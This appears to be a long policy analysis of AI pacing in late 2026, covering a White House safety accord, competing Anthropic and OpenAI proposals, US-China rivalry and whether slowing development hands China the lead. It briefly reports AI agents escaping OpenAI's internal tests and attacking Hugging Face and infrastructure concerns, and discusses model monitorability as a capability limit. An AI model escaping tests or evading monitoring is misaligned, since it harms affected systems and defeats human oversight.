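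Banks use similar layers, but a regulator with legal powers backs a bank's auditors. The accord has no such backing, and Trump called it "morally binding". Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" companies "should" adopt the four layers. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to work on standards, and they face no penalty for ignoring the rest.

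The accord also sets no standard for the controls to meet, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's weak controls were working as the company intended. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports psychologist Gary Marcus's complaint that the accord leaves out pacing, only weeks after several of the signatories had called for it. Gan expects the accord to change little because it limits neither speed nor compute.

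PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that companies don't have to publish their audit results, so their rivals may learn nothing from them. Publication might have made the accord more useful, because two careful teams can race when each wrongly believes the other is reckless, and credible audits would correct that mistake. The best argument for the accord is that it gives future legislators a starting point, since the signatories accept that turning its steps into law may make sense.

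### Two proposals in one day

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published competing plans within hours of each other. In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capability. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors. He still opposed stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

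Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what their models do. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and promised to publish its own figures over time.

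The company also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports the company's statement that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". This is what the race models predict for a developer that wants to be careful but cannot see what its rivals are doing.

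According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the plans is that OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement among developers, while Amodei would put the rules into law. OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic still published its own figures on 4 December, so the two rivals had begun to compare a number that each would normally keep secret. Anthropic also offered to work on the measure, although its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that the measure would be easy to game.

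### Are the companies sincere?

Some critics think the talk of danger is marketing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic appealed for a coordinated slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. Its November announcement of a training delay came eleven days after the shares began trading, and they rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original training date or verify the new one, and that the company released important models on 22 September and 9 November while calling for restraint.

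The same commentary contains the best reply. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus, in the section on risks to investors, along with a warning that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes the company did delay something. The rise in the share price is also hard to interpret, because a major stock index was adding Anthropic that day and funds that follow the index had to buy its shares. Marketing is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve a model the day before its annual developer conference.

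A second suspicion is that large companies want rules that would keep smaller ones out. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this. The worry is fair for mandatory audits and embedded evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily. It makes much less sense for rules that slow development, such as a capability limit or a waiting period, because they would hold back the leaders and give others time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its position would ask for audits but not for rules that slow development. Amodei asked for both, while the accord that six companies signed includes audits but no such rules.

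The hardest charge to answer is that each company wants only the others to slow down. In June Anthropic offered to pause only if its rivals paused too, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". In November it dropped that condition but gave itself a 14-day wait while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. A cynical company would make this offer, but so would a sincere one that wanted a common rule and expected to gain little by going first, so the statements reveal little about motives. Anthropic did at least accept the 14-day wait before anyone else agreed to do the same.

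### The race to the top

Anthropic's "Race to the Top" theory predicts that when one company takes precautions, others will follow. Amodei stresses that the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also thinks that job applicants push companies to copy good practices, and that customers and the press sometimes do too.

There is some evidence that competition leads AI companies to copy each other's precautions. Other developers wrote safety policies after Anthropic published the first one, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But looser promises have spread too. By 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. Competition seems to spread precautions best when they are visible and fairly easy to adopt, since a job applicant can ask about a published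 policy but can't easily find out how many weeks of testing a company skipped.

Copying can also weaken a practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both companies for letting evaluators in but finds that neither has given them the full access an employee has, largely because the companies have trade secrets to protect. METR, which assessed Anthropic in the autumn, reported that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is legitimate, and the secrecy may slow the race, but competition still limits what outsiders can learn from a practice that was supposed to make pacing verifiable.

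Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic runs two races at once, since its efforts to stay near the front give others a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes this tension but says the company's record vindicates the strategy. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows how fast or how carefully OpenAI and Google would have worked if Anthropic had never existed.

### When a precaution costs a company its position

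No frontier developer is known to have kept waiting after letting a close rival overtake it. OpenAI came closest in September 2026, when it stopped work on its most capable models and shelved a release in the same week that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. But it did so after a series of embarrassing accidents, and it released a successor within about two months.

AI companies have kept to delays of a few weeks under strong commercial pressure. Anthropic also kept to a four-month delay, but it had a lead at the time. Companies have been less firm about open-ended promises. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop for as long as safety required, and OpenAI wrote an exception into its policy before any rival had forced it to use one. This is more restraint than a pure power struggle would suggest, but it depends on how much each company thinks it can hold back and still compete.

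Companies may also have taken more precautions than they would have without the recent accidents. After the Hugging Face incident, a company that ignored the danger risked lawsuits, new laws and the loss of worried staff, so some caution was in its own interest. Anthropic has said that it will extend its training delay if its safeguards are not ready. Its caution will face a harder test in January 2027, when it will have public shareholders and may face a stronger model from OpenAI.

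## Are the United States and China racing to build advanced AI?

American AI companies that want to slow down usually say that China limits how much they can. In his September 2026 essay, for example, Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese developers. That argument depends on China continuing to race, but people mean several things when they say the two countries are racing. They may mean that leaders talk about AI as a race, that governments act as if they were in one, or that both countries have the same goal and expect to gain much more by reaching it first. Leaders clearly talk this way, at least in Washington. It is less clear how far governments act accordingly, and there is little evidence that they have the same goal.

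### What American leaders say and do

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country could not pause AI development without losing its edge to China. That November, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general.

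The two most recent US administrations have defined winning the AI race differently. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. The administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and chip restrictions became its main way of trying to keep China from reaching AGI first.

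Some of Trump's advisers reject that reasoning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, the goal is market share, and selling American chips to China can help the United States gain it, whereas the earlier reasoning implies that such sales could lose the race entirely.

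American policy now combines the two ideas. The government lets Nvidia sell China its second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence, but not its best chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips rented in overseas data centres. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that China's Commerce Ministry complained on 1 December about this rule, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and proposed limits on American investment.

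These measures cost American companies money, so they are better evidence of a race than speeches are. But the United States still allows China to buy some useful AI chips, which a government would be unlikely to do if it were convinced that the first country to AGI would dominate the world permanently. The policy looks more like strong technological rivalry alongside substantial trade.

The US military is adopting AI too. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, though most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles rather than general AI models. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. These plans show that the armed forces want to use AI, but not that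 they direct its development. In 2026 they also found that they did not fully control its use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Pentagon officials said they did not want to use AI for either purpose, but argued that a supplier could not dictate to the military.

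Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off or to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and each side won some of the early court rulings.

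Tomasik predicted in 2013 that the US military would eventually take over private AI projects, and the threat to compel Anthropic is the closest publicly known step toward that. But the dispute was over how the military could use a finished product, and Hegseth did not try to choose what Anthropic researched or how fast. The punishment also fits badly with an all-out race, in which a government would not normally try to drive away one of its own leading developers over contract terms. The government could do so because other American companies were ready to take Anthropic's place. For the same reason, Anthropic's refusal gave little protection against the uses it objected to, except to the extent that OpenAI's limits hold.

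### What China's leaders want from AI

China's leaders also set competitive goals. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of an AI race date largely from that plan. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to recognise the gaps in China's AI, particularly in chips and basic software, and to mobilise the whole nation's resources to close them.

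However, China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, mostly aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It sets a target for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Transformer notes that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will explore ways to develop general AI, but it doesn't commit the country to any of them.

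The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that replaces human thought. When a Chinese official says that China should pursue AGI, they may not mean what an American reader assumes.

Spending is better evidence of a race than language, and the Chinese state spends a lot on AI. In January 2025 it set up a 60-billion-yuan fund (about $8 billion) for AI companies, after a much larger one for chips. Bank of America estimated that year that capital spending on AI in China would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan (up to $98 billion), with the government supplying as much as 400 billion, which would be more than half. But the four largest American technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025, nearly all of it private money.

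Spending on data centres could support either a push for AGI or the wide use of ordinary AI, so the way the Chinese government organises its compute is better evidence of its aims. A state project to build AGI would probably have to gather the country's scarce advanced chips in one place, and Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to do that.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. But they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its share offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that making language models bigger will be enough, and thinks real AGI needs a body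 that can act in the world.

China's interest in applications could simply result from the American chip controls. A country that can't buy enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to say that it prefers to use smaller ones well. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make little sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. If that is the whole explanation, China might start racing for AGI as soon as it had the chips. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the AI Plus plan closely matches how the Communist Party imagined AI six years ago, before the controls began. So the preference for applications is probably genuine, though the shortage of chips must strengthen it.

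A country that wants AI mainly to raise productivity loses fairly little by coming second, because it can adopt what others have invented. In the two-laboratory example from the beginning, first place was worth 10 points and second place 2. Suppose the United States values the two places this way, while China thinks second place is worth 9, and the odds and the loss from the risk are unchanged.

| | United States takes care | United States hurries |
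|---|---|---|
| China takes care | China 9.5, US 6 | China 8.25, US 7 |
| China hurries | China 8.75, US 3 | China 8.5, US 5 |

China would rather be careful if the United States is careful. If the United States hurries, China gains by hurrying too, but only by a quarter of a point, compared with two points for a country that shared the American view. The United States hurries whatever China does. A race can therefore start even if only one country believes the prize is great. Better information about China's aims would not end the race by itself, unless Americans want to be first mainly because they fear what China would do if it got there first.

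### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and their governments began a new series of talks in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the talks left out chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry described this round as the first dialogue on AI between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

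Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington a few days later. The White House summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a channel for reporting incidents, and another exchange by November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

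Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slower pace less than two weeks earlier. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that Trump sees beating China as what matters most.

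A channel for discussing incidents can easily coexist with a race. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and both kept building missiles for years. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has described a real danger that such a channel addresses. If runaway AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's tests broke into Chinese infrastructure, it isn't clear how Washington would convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

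The leaders left the details for later, including what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. Stephen Wu, a fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also listed unsettled issues, including common definitions of serious risk and of loss of control, deadlines for reporting an incident, and consequences for failing to report one. Such rules would be much more useful than a telephone line, because they would oblige each government to tell the other about accidents it would rather hide.

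Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Bessent announced it afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's wording also shifted between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second would leave much more room for autonomous weapons.

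Xi's public remarks were more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi had made a narrower but clearer commitment in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed in writing that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

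The agreement also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic nine months earlier, when the administration punished the company for insisting on a limit close to the one Trump later accepted from Xi. The most likely explanation is that officials objected less to the limit than to a private company setting it.

The promised AI dialogue was separate from the Shenzhen meeting. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next session as due that month, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's udn, gives the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government is known to have announced any result by early December. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes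 linger*.

### How much of the race is talk?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous whether or not anybody is racing. People who believe they are in a race have less patience for careful discussion of how to make AI safe and widely beneficial. The talk can also start a race, since a country that hears its rival promise to win will want to speed up. They distinguished these dangers from those of a real race, such as neglected safety and a greater risk of war, and from the danger that a winner might gain too much power. They suggested that researchers speak of AI as a shared project instead.

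Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made the stronger claim that the story of two countries racing to AGI for a decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction" that could become true if enough people act on it. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its writer was working on with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources aren't independent. The article is most useful for its account of who spread the story and what they wanted from it.

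According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". Scale AI had previously won a $249 million Pentagon contract. OpenAI's advice to the government on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it as a reason to loosen copyright rules.

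Companies have also used China to argue against safety laws. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would let China take the lead. A campaign group funded by Meta ran similar advertisements in 2025.

Nvidia and Anthropic both argue that America must win the race, but they favor opposite policies. Nvidia wants to sell its chips abroad, and Anthropic wants to keep them from China. Each company's position suits its business, or at least doesn't harm it much. When people use the same premise to support opposite policies, their interests probably influence them more than the premise does. The premise could still be true, and some of these people clearly believe it. Transformer also has a connection to the dispute, which its article discloses. Its main funder,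 then called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the policy work behind the Biden administration's approach.

Chinese commentators have a similar suspicion. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in September in the state newspaper Global Times, reports the views of several experts. They thought that Amodei's call to slow down and the US government's refusal were both meant to hold China back. Amodei had given them some grounds for this view by asking for tighter chip controls in the same essay. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so. Talk of a race can therefore undermine an offer of restraint, since a rival that already expects deception will distrust the offer.

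It can also weaken people inside China who want more safety rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line made it very hard for those arguing for guardrails in China.

### Six beliefs about China catching up

In December 2026, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked why so many Americans think China is about to win when its models trail on the usual measures of capability. People in Washington had told her that the United States would feel safer about slowing down if its lead were larger. When she asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

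Qian traces the fear to six beliefs. Three are about what goes into AI, and she argues that none of them would matter much during a slowdown.

| Belief | Why people hold it | Qian's reply |
|---|---|---|
| China has more talent | It trains many scientists, and some prominent researchers have returned from America | Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much |
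| China has more electricity | It generates about twice as much as America | Industry uses almost two thirds of it, and China lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn the rest into compute |
| China has more data | The state collects a great deal and treats data as a strategic asset | Chinese makes up about 1.1 per cent of web content, and big Chinese platforms shut out other companies' data collectors |

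The reply about data depends on a change in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. They first train a model on a huge amount of general text, then on specialised tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the second stage took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while the first stage's share would fall from 67 to 7 per cent. A large stock of raw text is therefore worth less than it was, and Chinese companies still buy much of the specialised material.

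Her case on electricity is more mixed. She also points out that China generates less electricity per person than America, but this has little to do with whether China can power a data centre. The shortage of chips is a better argument, but only while the shortage lasts.

The other three beliefs are that China is better at making money from AI, at getting people to use its open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), and at spreading AI through its economy. This version of the fear is that America leads only at the frontier, so it must not give up any of that lead. Qian replies that many of these strengths do little to advance the frontier, and that people often confuse Chinese plans with Chinese achievements.

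Who is ahead depends on what the two countries are competing for. Downloads of Chinese models hardly matter if the goal is to build AGI first, but they do if the goal is, as David Sacks says, to have the world run on American technology. JPMorgan analysts, whom Qi quotes, think that American models still lead in capability but that China is competing hard on cost, openness and distribution. Americans can therefore be ahead in one contest and worried about another, which is easy to miss when both are called a "race".

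Qian concludes that the real problem is anxiety, which makes people seize on whatever evidence confirms it. This is plausible, but she bases it mainly on her own conversations and has not measured it. Still, the open-ended demand for a bigger lead matters, because if no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to slow down. Some American analysts reasoned similarly during the missile gap, treating Soviet hostility as proof of Soviet missiles.

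### What would remain without the talk

The contest is at least partly real, and critics can't explain all of it as a story that companies told to get contracts. Chinese developers have built very capable models, and several say they want to build AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. The army doesn't need AGI for that, and the American armed forces would have to respond even if nobody had called it a race.

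A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). China denies the accusations of theft that led to American sanctions. If the accusations are true, Chinese developers badly want to keep up, but a country content to come second would also copy the leader's methods to save money.

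Governments can change their intentions faster than their industries, and China's leaders may come to see AGI as Biden's officials did, perhaps because AI has begun to help build its own successors. A 2025 policy document that doesn't mention AGI is only modest reassurance about 2027, and governments don't publish everything, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A prudent American government would plan for the possibility that China will race to build AGI, which doesn't require assuming that China has already decided to.

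Some of the rivalry also comes from how each side responds to the other. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that China has ordered few H200 chips because it is trying to build its own, and that China is probably many years behind. Xi's drive for self-reliance began before the controls on AI chips, but the controls made it far more urgent. They may have both slowed Chinese AI and given China's leaders a stronger reason to treat it as a matter of national security. This is a security dilemma, and it would continue even if politicians stopped talking about a race.

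The United States and China are strategic rivals in AI, and each takes expensive steps because of the other. It isn't clear that they are racing to build AGI. Some powerful people in Washington have thought they are, and several companies in both countries are trying to build it, but there is no good public evidence that the Chinese state has made AGI a goal for which it would sacrifice a lot.

### Who sets the pace?

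Companies still drive frontier development in both countries. In the United States, they raise nearly all the money, decide which models to train, and keep the results secret even from one another. The government buys their products, controls where chips can go, and tries to remove rules that would slow construction. It did not decide when OpenAI would shelve a model or how long Anthropic would delay its next one.

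The Chinese government accounts for a larger share of AI spending than the American government does and has more power over companies, but it has used both mainly to spread AI through the economy. Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) build the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. A secret state project is possible in either country, but it would need a great many advanced chips, and China doesn't have many to spare.

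So far, the power-struggle view describes companies more accurately than states. Governments have mattered most in deciding whether anyone can slow development. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they can't hold back much without rules that bind their competitors, and only governments can impose such rules. Trump has said that he and Xi both want moderate safety regulation, but that he won't accept any that destroys "trillions of dollars of value". Neither he nor Xi has proposed limiting the speed of development.

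## Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

The main argument against burdensome precautions is that an American law could hold OpenAI and Anthropic to a common rule, but not their Chinese rivals DeepSeek and Moonshot. Amodei makes a milder version of the argument, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he fears a Chinese lead partly because Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. He thinks that even if those developers escaped a disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

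Officials make a stronger claim. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Amodei thinks a country can use some of its lead for safety work, whereas the officials' version implies that no delay is safe. That can't be literally true if the lead is several months long, because a week's delay would leave nearly all of it. The claim makes more sense if every week of a lead is extremely valuable, or if slowing down would be hard to reverse.

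Even Amodei's time budget looks too small for what he wants. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and develops AI at half speed while China continues at full speed. China would catch up after 14 months, so the slowdown gives only seven extra months for safety work, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he therefore also wants tighter chip controls and better protection against smuggling and theft, which he thinks could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if China slows down more than America does, but pursuing both makes it harder to get the Chinese cooperation that his plan eventually needs.

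### How far behind is China?

The most widely used estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability and compares when each country's models reached the same level. Since 2023, the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

How far the newest Chinese models trail the best American ones depends on the measure. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in the company's own tests it beat some of the best American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index and found that American models had reached that level about four to five months earlier. If recent trends continue, the leading Chinese companies would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, nearly nine months after it came out.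 On a different index, which gives more weight to everyday coding and agent tasks, Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind.

Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that a joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a score gap of only 2.7 per cent between the two countries' top models, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. That could still amount to a lead of months, because when most models do well on a test, the last few points may take that long to gain.

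All these estimates are based on public releases. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, they understate the American lead by about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### How much does China gain by following?

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed if American ones slowed down. That would be wrong if much of their speed comes from fast-following, or staying close behind a leader cheaply by learning from its published ideas, released models and proven methods. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding behind another to escape the wind. Followers can train a model on a better model's answers (distillation), buy older training data at a discount, copy efficiency gains that someone else has proved, or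 steal secrets.

ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind with the help of distillation, or copying from American models, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. The second figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. It estimated that this alone should give them a 13-month lead, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. It also estimated, from limited experimental evidence, that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

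Since 16 is four doublings, the institute's estimate implies that each doubling of compute corresponds to about 3.25 months. The result therefore depends heavily on which compute figures are used. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a ratio of nine to one nationally and 3.5 to one between a leading laboratory in each country. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that estimated the United States had 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 per cent.

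| Compute compared | American advantage | Lead from compute alone | Left for fast-following to explain, if the actual gap is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top laboratories in each country | 16 times | 13 months | 6 months |
| Whole countries, Parrack | 9 times | About 10 months | About 3 months |
| Whole countries, Federal Reserve | 5.3 times | About 8 months | About 1 month |
| One leading laboratory in each | 3.5 times | About 6 months | None |

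It isn't obvious which row is the right comparison. A company trains its models on its own chips, which is a reason to use the last row. But ideas spread between American companies, so each one also benefits from the others' experiments, and the other rows may fit better. The estimate of 13 to 14 months could therefore be much too high.

There is more direct evidence that Chinese companies follow closely. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign involving 151 million exchanges with Claude, which Alibaba would have had little reason to run if it learned nothing from it. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag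 fits a regular cycle of copying. This is weaker evidence, because the lag would also be steady if the ratio between the two countries' compute were steady.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects some copiers to get around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow by itself, and American companies could slow down for longer without losing it.

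### Delaying release is different from slowing development

Suppose fast-following saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies start releasing each new model six months later. Chinese companies would then have older models to learn from, so ChinaTalk argues that the gap between the two countries' best public models may hardly change. If a Chinese developer would be 13 months behind without help, and all the help comes from released models, the example works out as follows once both sides have adjusted.

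| Extra delay before release | China behind America's public models | China behind America's internal models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 13 months |

A six-month delay does not reduce America's public lead in this comparison, and it nearly doubles the lead inside the laboratories. But after six months China has no more help to lose, so each further month of delay shortens the public lead by a month. Delay also protects the lead less if spies, departing staff and conference gossip supply part of the help. If they supply half, a six-month delay leaves China four months behind the public models.

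*America First*, an earlier piece in the newsletter mtslive, makes a similar argument. It admits that the argument is speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models had already made public. Nobody seems to have measured this well, and a low figure would undermine the argument.

Delaying a release gives a company time to test a model before customers use it, but the company can keep building stronger models in the meantime. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from an internal test, so holding back a public release would not have stopped them. ChinaTalk therefore doesn't count release delays as pacing.

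Limiting development slows capability growth, but it also gives up more of the lead. The loss is smaller than it might seem because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If each doubling is worth 3.25 months and fast-following always recovers half of the leader's advantage, cutting American research compute has these effects.

| American research compute | Advantage over China | Lead without fast-following | Actual lead |
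|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | About 10 months | About 5 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | About 3 months |
| A sixteenth | Equal | None | None |

American companies could give up three quarters of their research compute and still be about three months ahead. The lead shrinks slowly because rivals have less to copy when the leader is less far ahead. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would erase a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

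The table relies on past trends, which may no longer hold now that AI does part of the research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that more compute lets a company run more experiments and find better methods, which then let it do more with the same compute. If so, a company that cuts its compute slows down further every month.

A 16-fold lead can't make up for the common rule in Gan's model, which would cut research compute more than 800-fold. Amodei's limit is therefore probably too strict for a moderate slowdown, but he is right that anything close to a pause would require China to slow down too.

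### What do ordinary safety rules cost?

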